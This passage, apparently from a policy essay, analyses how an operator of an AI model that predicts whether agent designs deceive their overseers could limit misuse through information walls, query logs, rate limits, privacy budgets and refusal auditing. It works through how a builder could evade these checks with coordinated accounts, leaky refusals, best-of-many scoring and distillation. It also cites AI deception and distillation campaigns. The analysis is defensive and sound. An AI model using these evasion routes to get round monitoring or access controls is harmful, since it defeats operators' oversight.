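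In their model, every file o belongs to one company's dataset, y(o), and every dataset belongs to a conflict-of-interest class, x(o), which groups companies that compete with each other. A person s may read o only if this condition holds for every file o′ that s has already read:

y(o′) = y(o) or x(o′) ≠ x(o)

A person may read a new file only if they have already read files from the same company, or have read nothing about any other company in its class, such as oil companies. An analyst can start with any company, but after reading one oil company's files, they may read a bank's files and not another oil company's.

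Suppose five agent companies have submitted designs to the predictor, and the operator puts them in one class. A researcher who reads the explanation of D, which belongs to the first company, can then read nothing about the other four companies' designs. Brewer and Nash proved that such a class needs at least as many people as datasets for every dataset to have a reader, so the operator would need at least five researchers. The field could supply five, but none of them could compare designs from different companies, which is often how researchers find out why one agent lies and another doesn't.

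That version protects the companies from one another. To separate safety work from agent building, the operator could instead make the predictor's explanations and an employer's agent-development files two datasets in the same class. Anyone who had read one could not read the other. This would barely affect the university researcher, but the company researcher has probably been reading the development files since the first day at work and so could never read an explanation.

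Brewer and Nash also bar anyone who can read unsanitised information in one dataset from writing to another, since that person could otherwise copy secrets between them. Information is "sanitised" if nobody can trace it to the company it came from. For the predictor, the term would have to mean that the text doesn't reveal how to improve an agent. If the company researcher could read the explanation, the rule would therefore block a memo that included it but allow one that gave only the 4%.

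A company that wanted explanations could set up a small safety team with no access to development files. The team would read why D fails and tell the engineers only whether D may go ahead. This separation is more precise than dividing people by employer or by project. It would work for a yes-or-no decision about release, but it would stop working once the engineers asked what to change.

There is also a gap in the enforcement. In a bank, one employer controls both sets of files and can record who opens them. The operator can see who has read the predictor's explanations but not who has opened the agent company's code. The company would have to let an outside auditor inspect its access records, and no record would show what two colleagues said to each other in the canteen. (Deliberate leaking is a separate problem, because the wall at least helps people who are trying to keep a secret.)

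### Publication, and MIRI's attempt to restrict it

Safety findings would reach agent builders even if no researcher changed jobs, because researchers publish. The best-known example is training on human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people pick the better of two short clips, about 900 times. They were trying to solve the safety problem of giving AI systems goals that are hard to write down.

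In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, which had the same kind of training, came out later that year. The method also helped teach models to decline harmful requests, so publishing it wasn't simply a loss for safety. But a screener in 2017 would have approved the project with no way of knowing that it would help launch an industry.

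MIRI worried about discoveries of this kind and responded in November 2018 by announcing that it would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit for safety.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), by its then executive director Nate Soares, illustrates the uncertainty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower limits for a result, so users know how large the error can be. It makes computations more trustworthy but not faster, and a safety finding like that could be shared with everyone. Probability theory was central to the discovery of the machine learning that sorts photographs of cats, although it can't sort them by itself. Soares thought a successful theory of alignment could turn out like either of them, and that it might take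 years to find out which. He called alignment and capabilities work "close enough neighbors" that many insights deserve suspicion until someone has shown them to be harmless.

Soares gave another reason that had less to do with agent builders. Researchers who expected to publish had been avoiding ideas that might prove dangerous, including many of the ideas most worth having. They reported that they could think more freely in closed rooms and at retreats. Soares didn't want them to have "walls within their own heads". If the same applies to a predictor, researchers might ask it better questions if they knew that its explanations would stay within a small group. The only evidence for this is what MIRI's own staff said about themselves.

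Soares admitted that the policy also made it harder to collaborate with outsiders who worked on the same problems. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reports that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, saw some value in the attempt because it would at least generate data about the consequences.

The data turned out to be poor. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether this was because of how MIRI had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. He was judging the research, not the secrecy, and outsiders can't separate the two because they never saw most of the work. They also can't tell whether the policy kept anything useful from agent builders,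 since the research may have produced little worth withholding.

Bourgon's update doesn't assess the policy either. It explains that MIRI moved its main effort to policy and communications in 2023, after losing hope that technical work would succeed in time. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a potential donor complained that MIRI had withheld most of its work and asked for a list of outputs and costs. An employee, speaking personally, replied that fear of speeding up AI wasn't why MIRI published no such list. The employee thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee called the Agent Foundations team's work, much of which MIRI had published, a "slam dunk" because its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency across AI.

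That praise would worry the operator of a predictor a little, since ideas that spread across AI also reach people who build agents. The complaint matters more, because an operator that forbade its users to publish would leave funders and other researchers unable to judge whether the restricted access was improving safety. As a compromise, the operator could let an outside board read everything and publish its verdict on the programme without the findings.

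### Whether any laboratory makes an exception for alignment researchers

An AI company that could reliably recognise alignment researchers could exempt them from safeguards on questions about AI development. As of November 2026, no laboratory appears to have announced such an exemption, though private arrangements may exist. In its announcements about the Fable 5 safeguard, Anthropic offers outside researchers a weaker model and no way to apply for the stronger one.

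Critics objected partly because the restriction had no exemption. They feared it would prevent academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest, according to Understanding AI. Goldman reported that Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained on behalf of people who develop AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Some of these people build autonomous systems, so they are agent builders too, though their purpose is excellent. An exemption for alignment researchers would not help them. Exempting anyone with a good purpose would, but that exemption would soon cover a large part of the industry.

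Anthropic treats other subjects differently. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research and promises "trusted access pathways". For defensive cybersecurity work, it gave a small number of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, according to *Redeploying Fable 5*.

There are at least two possible reasons for the difference. The safeguard on AI development mostly concerns training very large models, which few alignment researchers do, so an exemption may not be worth the trouble. It is also easier to identify a cybersecurity defender than an alignment researcher, especially when the applicant works for a rival of the company that decides. An operator of a predictor would have to decide who counts as an alignment researcher, because every request would be about AI development, and it would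 have to invent a scheme for doing so that no laboratory has publicly tried.

### How well a separation could work

Separation doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, which is the best argument for it. Wybitul argues that experts can at least sometimes split dangerous knowledge into parts and restrict only some of them, and notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already lists the precursors of chemical weapons along with the weapons themselves. For a predictor, the natural split is between the forecast and the explanation. Many people need to know that D has a 4% chance of deceiving its overseers, but far fewer need to know why, and strict rules are much easier to run for those few dozen people than for a whole field.

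The operator could also combine the dividing lines. Suppose that 60 honest researchers from outside the companies and 20 agent builders apply to see explanations. The figures here are invented.

| Check | Honest researchers who pass | Agent builders who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 90% | 30% |
| Project | 95% | 50% |
| Past record | 80% | 40% |
| All three, if independent | 68% | 6% |
| People admitted | 41 | about 1 |

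The checks turn away 19 honest researchers and admit only one builder. In practice they would admit more builders, because the checks aren't independent. A builder who sets up a convincing safety non-profit to pass the employer check will also have prepared a convincing project and hired someone with the right record. If everyone who passes the first check passes the others, the operator admits six builders instead of one.

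Researchers who change jobs after admission could matter just as much. If one in ten of the 41 admitted researchers takes a job building agents each year, about four people a year will take explanations with them, compared with the one builder who got through three independent checks. An operator with a limited budget should therefore probably spend less on screening applicants and more on limiting what each admitted researcher learns, using project accounts and a ban on the most closely related work.

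The case against separation is that safety researchers and agent builders often need the same fact. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of concepts that harmless work needs. D's poor memory looks like an example, and no rule about who may ask can separate the harmful part of that fact from the harmless part. Separation also gives the explanations to the people with the least power over D, because the company that will build D employs the people who could change its design.

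Separation seems workable for outside researchers who study agents and don't advise anyone who builds them. For the company researcher, the operator could release the 4% and give the explanation only to a walled-off team, if the company is willing to create one and let auditors inspect it. That team could stop D, but if the company wanted to repair D, someone would have to tell the engineers what was wrong with it.

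## Logging queries and limiting their rate

After admitting the university researcher, the operator still can't be sure that the researcher will keep to the approved project, or that the engineer isn't using an account under another name. It can only learn this from the questions sent from each account. A query log records those questions, and a rate limit gives the operator time to read the log before the model has given too many answers. The evidence on both measures comes from companies that host language models, and most of their users don't ask about AI designs.

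### What a useful log records

Suppose the engineer has obtained an account by posing as a safety researcher and is working through forty variants of design D. One entry in the log might look like this:

| Field | Example | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Account 212 | Contact the user or close the account |
| Organisation and project | A safety non-profit studying deception | Compare the question with the approved purpose |
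| Question | Variant 17 of D, "this system deceives its overseers during a month-long task" | Find similar questions from other accounts |
| Answer | 9%, explanation withheld | Work out what the user now knows |
| Screening verdict | Released in part | Find mistakes in the filter |
| Time | 14 March, 02:10 | Put the questions in order |
| Version | Predictor 3.2 | Tell a change in D from a change in the predictor |

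This entry looks innocent. Forty of them in order would show somebody changing D's memory a little at a time to see what happens.

The logs that OpenAI keeps to detect abuse may include a customer's prompts, the model's responses, and the results of OpenAI's filters. By default, OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people.

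### How long companies keep the text, and who reads it

Some business customers don't want the provider to keep anything. OpenAI offers approved customers zero data retention, which means it doesn't store prompts or responses after processing a request. Anthropic had a similar arrangement, but excluded its most capable models from it when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It would keep all prompts to these models and all responses from them for 30 days.

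Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests, such as a jailbreak in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic stores conversations for 30 days, then deletes them unless its software has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a separate log that they can't alter records each time they do. Customers couldn't avoid having their data stored by using AWS, Amazon's cloud service, because it blocked requests to Fable 5 from anyone who hadn't switched on data sharing.

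Many customers refused to accept the retention rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Less than three months after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced an alternative, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The records can stay in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches them for signs of misuse and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days of retention as the default, but eligible customers can choose zero retention until the new system is ready.

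OpenAI had previewed its own version two weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems will compare a customer's related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff see the text. OpenAI will learn only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act. A customer who appeals may choose to share the conversation.

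Both systems work best if the customer also wants to stop the misuse. A bank will act on a flag because it wants to know if a thief is using its password. An agent company whose engineer has found a way to repair D has no such reason to act, and if only the company received the flags, nobody else would learn of it. OpenAI's version would suit a predictor better because the operator would at least get the alert. But if about half of a predictor's flags are false alarms, as in the earlier example, an operator that closed accounts without reading the questions would expel about as many honest users as builders. The operator would probably have to store the questions itself and accept that some companies won't use the predictor as a result.

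### From a record to a closed account

Anthropic's staff can't read millions of conversations, so software sorts them first. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A language model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as the user's task. The software then groups conversations with similar attributes, and another model writes a title and a short summary for each group. The software arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

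When Clio is used to research how people use Claude, it discards groups of conversations that come from too few accounts, and a model removes any summary that contains private information. Anthropic drops both protections when it looks for misuse, and authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. In one case, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinated, and removed them. They also found accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude.

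These cases are the closest evidence for what would happen if fifty accounts sent a predictor variants of D. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so the engineer couldn't hide by rewording the questions. But fifty students assigned the same published design would produce a similar group. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't establish what users intend and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It would therefore miss the one explanation that reveals D's fault.

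A person has to settle such cases. For account 212, a review might go as follows:

1. Software flags the account because its last forty questions describe almost the same design.
2. An authorised reviewer reads them and compares them with the project that the operator approved.
3. The reviewer asks the user for an explanation and lowers the account's limit in the meantime.
4. If the explanation is good, the reviewer restores the limit. If it isn't, the operator issues a warning or closes the account, and checks the user's colleagues.
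5. Somebody else hears any appeal.

Anthropic takes no automatic action based only on the groups of conversations that its Clio tool identifies, and it generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation. A predictor's operator might have to be stricter, because a user who is warned after a violation still has the predictor's answer.

The log can deter people who expect the operator to read it and who have something to lose. If a company later releases an agent with an unusual memory, the operator can also use the log to look up who asked about that kind of memory and what the predictor told them. That wouldn't prove where the company got the idea, but the operator would know which answers to treat as public. Neither use requires the operator to read the log quickly, but the lookup fails if the operator deleted the records after 30 days and the agent appeared a year later.

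Preventing misuse requires reviewing flags quickly. If the engineer using account 212 asks 100 questions a day and the reviewer takes a week to reach the flag, the engineer will have received another 700 answers by then.

### Thieves and courts

If users ask 1,000 questions a day, a 30-day log holds 30,000 questions and answers. It contains designs that companies submitted in confidence, researchers' unpublished ideas, and the predictor's most sensitive explanations. Someone who stole the log would get all this without passing an identity check or being slowed by a rate limit. Wybitul acknowledges that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends tools like Clio for logging and auditing.

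Summaries protect users to some extent. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each through Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups saw categories and percentages but no conversations, and auditors from Imperial College London couldn't identify any users. A predictor's operator could let outsiders check its refusals in the same way. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patient conversations they targeted. A summary can also do damage without identifying anyone. For example, a rival who read "Attempts to fix planning failures by adding written notes" would learn what other people are trying.

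Courts can demand logs too. In the United States, The New York Times, other news organisations and many authors are suing OpenAI for using their work to train its models. The news organisations asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, and they accepted. (Lee writes that OpenAI had preserved tens of billions of logs and that the sample was 0.5% of them, which would make the total only four billion.)

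In October 2025 OpenAI changed its position and proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. According to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance obligeant OpenAI* (2026), it objected that each log was a complete conversation, and that reading one was like overhearing a whole private discussion rather than a five-second excerpt. A magistrate judge rejected the proposal, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order to produce the whole sample.

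Logs without any of the plaintiffs' works still counted as relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with those works. Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy. He considered that interest adequately protected because the sample was small compared with the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with the logs. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily.

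These safeguards would protect a predictor's users less. Removing the researcher's name from a question about D leaves the specification of D, which is the part worth protecting. Even a small sample of the log might include its best explanation. If an agent builder were asking for the logs, the most important safeguard would be the order restricting their use. A judge could allow only outside lawyers and experts to see the logs and bar those people from related work for a time, as patent courts do.

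Deleting the logs doesn't remove the legal risk. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding tools that could search them. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main dispute, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. An operator would be safer setting a fixed deletion schedule on its first day than adopting one after somebody threatened to sue.

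Users may complain about having their logs reviewed. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Each additional person who reviews a predictor's logs also learns why D fails.

The operator of a predictor like the Scientist AI could reduce the risk from a stolen log by storing only the questions and not the answers. A thief would then get the researchers' designs but not the predictor's assessments of them. Because such a predictor is stateless, an investigator could still recover the probability it gave by putting the logged question to the same version again. The operator would have to keep every old version and check that the explanations also come out the same.

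### How long a rate limit delays a builder

One answer may be enough to reveal D's fault, and no rate limit can stop that. A limit helps against someone who needs many answers. If the builder needs N answers, k accounts cooperate and each account may ask r questions a day, the work takes T days:

T = N / (k × r)

N depends on how much each answer reveals. If N is 20,000 and each account may ask 100 questions a day, one account needs 200 days, but fifty accounts working together need only four. Cooperation on this scale is realistic, since Anthropic has found networks of coordinated accounts and OpenAI cites coordination across accounts as one reason for its new monitoring.

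The operator could lower r, but that would also slow the university researcher. To make fifty accounts take 200 days, the operator would have to allow each only two questions a day. Suppose the researcher needs 2,000 answers to find out how D's honesty varies with its training data. The study would take 20 days at 100 questions a day, but almost three years (1,000 days) at two a day.

Lowering the limit can't put the researcher ahead. If the researcher needs M answers and has one account, the builder finishes first when

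N / (k × r) < M / r, which simplifies to k > N / M

The limit r cancels out. Here N / M is 10, so a builder with eleven accounts finishes before the honest researcher, who has only one, whatever the limit is. A stricter limit delays both by the same factor, and the builder can respond by opening more accounts.

The operator can change this by making everyone at a verified organisation share one daily limit. The table assumes that all fifty of the builder's accounts belong to one company.

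| Limit | Builder with 50 accounts, 20,000 answers | Researcher working alone, 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a day per account | 4 days | 20 days |
| 2 a day per account | 200 days | 1,000 days |
| 100 a day per organisation | 200 days | 20 days |
| 1,000 a day for all users together | At least 20 days | At least 2 days |

If all of an organisation's accounts share one limit, the company gains nothing by opening more accounts. To finish sooner, it would have to set up more organisations, and five would cut the time to 40 days. How hard that would be depends on how strictly the operator checks new organisations.

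Pooling slows research most at large universities. If ten researchers share 100 questions a day, each gets ten, and the 2,000-answer study takes 200 days again. The operator could give larger organisations a larger allowance, but a company with fifty approved users would then regain most of the query speed it lost to pooling. It seems better to grant extra questions for a particular study. The researcher would explain why the study needs 2,000 answers, and a reviewer would approve that number once.

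A limit across all users works even if the operator can't tell which accounts are cooperating. At 1,000 questions a day in total, nobody can get 20,000 answers in under 20 days. But a builder with enough accounts could use up most of the allowance and leave honest researchers waiting, so the operator also needs a pooled limit. The operator could also cap the number of questions from all users about close variants of one design. That would slow down a group of accounts all working on D, but also researchers all studying a design that had just been in the news.

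Researchers often need many answers in a short time and then none for weeks. An allowance of 3,000 questions every 30 days, instead of 100 a day, would let the university researcher finish the study in an afternoon. A builder with one account would gain little, needing 180 days instead of 200. But the builder could get 3,000 answers before anyone looked at the log.

A builder with k accounts, each limited to r questions a day, gets k × r × d answers if the operator closes the accounts d days after the first suspicious question. With fifty accounts, a daily limit of 100 questions per account and a two-day review, the builder gets 10,000 answers, half of what the work requires. If the fifty accounts share a limit of 100 questions a day, the builder gets 200 answers, or 1% of what the work requires.

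A builder who stays within the rate limit on a single account needs 200 days to ask 20,000 questions, which gives the operator that long to notice. But if the operator deletes its records after 30 days, a reviewer can see at most 3,000 of those questions at any time. The operator could delete the text on schedule and keep only a count of how many questions each organisation has asked about each family of designs. A thief or a court would learn much less from this count than from the questions themselves, and a reviewer could still see that one small non-profit had asked about D every day since March.

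## How permitted answers add up

A count of questions shows how often a user asked about design D, but not what the user could work out from the answers. The harm threshold, the menu of safety failures and the assess-only rule each apply to one answer at a time. Even if the operator correctly decides whether to permit each answer, a user may still be able to combine the permitted answers to work out what the operator wanted to withhold.

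Statisticians have studied this problem for decades because census offices and hospitals want to publish totals without revealing individual records. Their results apply to a predictor only by analogy, and the analogy fails in the cases where an operator would most want to rely on it.

### Rebuilding a database from its totals

Two totals can be enough to reveal private information about one person. Suppose a hospital reports that 41 of its 300 employees have diabetes, and later that 40 of the 299 employees other than the director do. Readers can't tell from either total alone whether a particular employee has diabetes, but by subtracting the second from the first they can learn that the director does.

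The hospital could add a small random error to each total. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors give little protection against many questions. In their model, a database holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each person, and anyone may ask how many people in a chosen group have a "yes". Every answer is wrong by at most E. Their first result concerns an attacker who has an answer for every possible group:

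1. The attacker looks for any list of yeses and noes that agrees with every answer to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true one qualifies.
2. Some people may have a "yes" on this list although the truth is "no". The true count for that group is zero, and the list's count is the size of the group. The database's answer lies within E of both, so the group has at most 2E members.
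3. The same reasoning allows at most 2E mistakes in the other direction, so the list contains no more than 4E mistakes.

With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 people right. Nobody could ask about every group, since 1,000 people form more groups than there are atoms in the universe. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that an attacker can recover almost the whole list by asking about far fewer groups, chosen at random. The number of groups needed grows only a little faster than the number of people, and the errors only have to stay well below the square root of the number of people, about 32 here. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes the lesson Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth's textbook draws from such results: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

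The US Census Bureau tried an attack of this kind on its own 2010 census. It had published billions of figures, many about single city blocks. Before making the tables, it had swapped some households' records with others and kept the details secret, as the blog *Ted is writing things* explains. The Bureau's researchers reconstructed individual records from the tables, then matched them with files containing names. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) reports the Bureau's claim that an attacker with an accurate file of names could identify 179 million people, about 58% of the population.

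Muralidhar disputes that claim, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would attach different names to the records, so matches from one reconstruction prove little. The Bureau's later paper, *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), answers part of this objection. It reports that the published tables alone let an attacker confirm a perfect reconstruction in 70% of census blocks, home to 97 million people. The dispute would matter less for a predictor. If an engineer's collected answers fit three explanations of why D fails, the engineer can build a repaired version for each and see which works.

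### A limit on the total

Privacy researchers responded by limiting what all the answers together may reveal. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork observes that people usually blame privacy loss on poor control over who gets information, where it flows or how it is used. She addresses the problem that remains when all those controls work, which an operator with perfect identity checks and logs would still face.

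Her answer is differential privacy, which adds random error and measures how much any one person's record can affect the result. Take two databases, D₁ and D₂, that differ only in one person's record. An answering method has privacy loss ε if, for every possible answer a,

P(a | D₁) ≤ e^ε × P(a | D₂)

With ε = 0.1, including the director's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 1.11. If a database gives k answers with a loss of ε each, the total loss is at most k × ε. Ten answers at 0.1 give a total of 1 and a factor of 2.7, which still leaves an attacker quite unsure. A hundred answers give a total of 10 and a factor of about 22,000, which may leave no doubt. The database's owner therefore sets a limit on the total loss, called a privacy budget, and stops answering when the total reaches it. The Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census. When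 its researchers applied the system to the 2010 data, it greatly reduced the share of people an attacker could identify, and the statistics still met the Bureau's quality requirements.

The same addition shows how the rule in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety case can fail. The rule withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by α or more. Suppose α is 0.3 and a user gets 20 answers, each of which raises the log-odds by 0.25. All 20 pass, but together they raise the log-odds by 5, enough to raise a 1% chance of harm to 60%.

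Giving the predictor the user's earlier answers doesn't solve this by itself, because if those answers count in both probabilities, the starting point rises with every question and each new increase still looks small. The operator would have to compare the chance of harm given everything the user has received with the chance if the user had received nothing. In this example, the total would be 0.5 after the second answer, and the system would refuse.

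### When a refusal gives the answer away

An auditor is a person or program that checks for such breaches. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish offline auditing, which looks through past answers for a breach, from online auditing, which decides whether to answer each new question as it arrives. An operator that can't take answers back needs online auditing, but refusing to answer a question can also reveal a secret.

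Suppose three colleagues' salaries are secret, but anyone may ask for the highest salary in a group, and an auditor refuses questions whose answers would reveal one person's salary. Someone asks about Ana, Ben and Carla, learns that the highest is $90,000, and then asks about Ana and Ben only. If the true answer is $90,000, the auditor can release it, because nobody can tell which of the two earns that much. If it is lower, Carla must earn $90,000, so the auditor refuses. The auditor refuses only in that case, so the refusal also reveals Carla's salary.

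In *Denials leak information* (2013), Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim solve this with simulatable auditing, which they first described in 2005. The auditor decides using only what the asker already knows: the earlier questions, their answers and the new question. If any answer that fits this history would expose someone, the auditor refuses, whatever the true answer is. The asker could have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing from it. But the auditor sometimes refuses even when the true answer is harmless, as it is here if Ana or Ben earns $90,000.

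The harm-threshold rule fails this test because its second copy of the predictor reads the answer before deciding. If the operator withholds only explanations that name a repairable fault, an engineer who receives "9%, explanation withheld" learns that the variant has such a fault. The engineer can submit forty variants and note which explanations are released. If the explanation is withheld for one variant but released after a change, the change has probably removed the fault.

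The operator could base refusals only on the submitted specification, for example by withholding explanations for every design above a certain computing budget. Refusals would then reveal nothing, but the university researcher would lose many harmless explanations. Offering only numerical answers also passes the test, provided the operator never withholds a number because of its value.

### Where the analogy fails

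A privacy budget works because users need totals, while the secrets it protects are about individuals. If 10,000 people in a city of 100,000 have diabetes, an error of 50 in the published count hardly matters to a health official, but it can hide whether any particular person has the disease.

Random error in the answers can't hinder the engineer without also hindering the safety researcher. If one variant of D has a 9% chance of deceiving its overseers and another has 4%, an error large enough to hide the difference from the engineer also hides it from the researcher, who needs to know which change made the agent less honest.

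A budget also needs a unit, and design knowledge doesn't have one. Differential privacy measures how far one record can shift an answer. The operator could count bits instead, but an answer's size doesn't show how useful it is. A whole percentage from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits, so 1,000 such scores fit in less than a kilobyte. The sentence "D loses track of its plans after a few hours" takes about a twentieth of that space, yet an engineer might well prefer it to the scores. The operator could also estimate how much each answer helps a builder, as the harm threshold requires, but these estimates would be guesses with no mathematical guarantee.

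### Choosing the best of 1,000 designs

The assess-only rule lets the predictor score designs but not propose them. Answers can add up under this rule even without explanations from the predictor or clever questions from the engineer. An engineer can write a program that generates 1,000 variants of D, each with a small random change, has the predictor estimate how often each would succeed at month-long tasks, and keeps the best one.

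If quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the scores are exact, the best of 1,000 variants is on average about 3.2 standard deviations better than the average variant. The standard deviation measures how much the variants differ in quality. The last column of the table assumes an average success rate of 20% and a standard deviation of five percentage points.

| Variants scored | Expected lead of the best one, in standard deviations | Success rate of the best one |
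|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 28% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 39% |

The predictor gave 1,000 ordinary assessments and no proposals. The engineer got the design advice by comparing the assessments at home.

Errors in real scores would reduce the gain. If the errors vary as much as the variants, the best-scoring variant is about 2.3 standard deviations above average instead of 3.2. The bell curve is also a generous assumption, because most random changes break a working design.

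The engineer can get more from the same 1,000 questions by using each batch of answers to choose the next questions, instead of asking everything at once. For example, the engineer can score 500 variants, then make 500 new ones from the best and score those. If the second group varies as much as the first did, the final design is about six standard deviations above the original average. The second round would probably add less than the first, because improvements usually become harder to find, but the engineer would still do better than with a single round.

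### Answers that users share or publish

A privacy budget normally covers the whole database and is shared by everyone who queries it, because people can pool their answers. If fifty researchers each stay within a personal limit and receive 20 scores for different variants of D, together they have 1,000 scores.

Users can help a builder without intending to or even knowing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on how people abused its Claude models, describes proxy services that resell access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. The operators often save users' conversations without telling them, then sell the transcripts. According to the report, the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought such transcripts to train its own model. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, allegedly set up a proxy service through a shell company and offered only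 American models on it, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax wanted the transcripts.

A consultancy with a vetted account could use a predictor to run a similar business. It could offer start-ups cheap safety reviews, submit their questions to the predictor and keep the answers. Every start-up would have an honest reason to ask, but after a few hundred reviews the consultancy would hold a collection of scored designs that the operator would never have released to one customer.

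Published results add up in the same way, and anyone can read them. A paper that gives the predicted chance of deception for 50 variants of one design is sensible safety research, and a careful reviewer might approve it. Two hundred such papers give everyone predictions for 10,000 designs. The Census Bureau's tables were also innocuous individually, and the harm came from reading them together. A reviewer would therefore have to compare a new paper with everything already published, including work based on other methods.

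The operator could ask authors to publish ranges such as "below 5%" and leave out the full specifications. This would make the papers much less useful for choosing the best variant, but other researchers couldn't repeat the work without applying for access.

### Copying the predictor

Someone who collects enough of a predictor's answers can use them to train a substitute, and then no longer needs to query the original. This method is called distillation. A developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, using the teacher's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The predictor's operator would have no control over a student trained on its answers.

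Nobody has distilled a design-predicting model, but in 2026 several companies reported large campaigns to distil language models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report describes further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The table gives Anthropic's main figures.

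| Accused developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
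| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

According to Lawfare, Anthropic had earlier written to American lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two counts shouldn't be added.

OpenAI found a smaller campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning, the steps a model works through before its final answer. The first activity dates to early July, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. On 24 and 25 July, the company saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, then traced related activity to a cluster of over 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI linked a core group to people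 associated with Moonshot but couldn't say whether everyone involved worked for the same organisation. OpenAI gave no success rate, and Moonshot had denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

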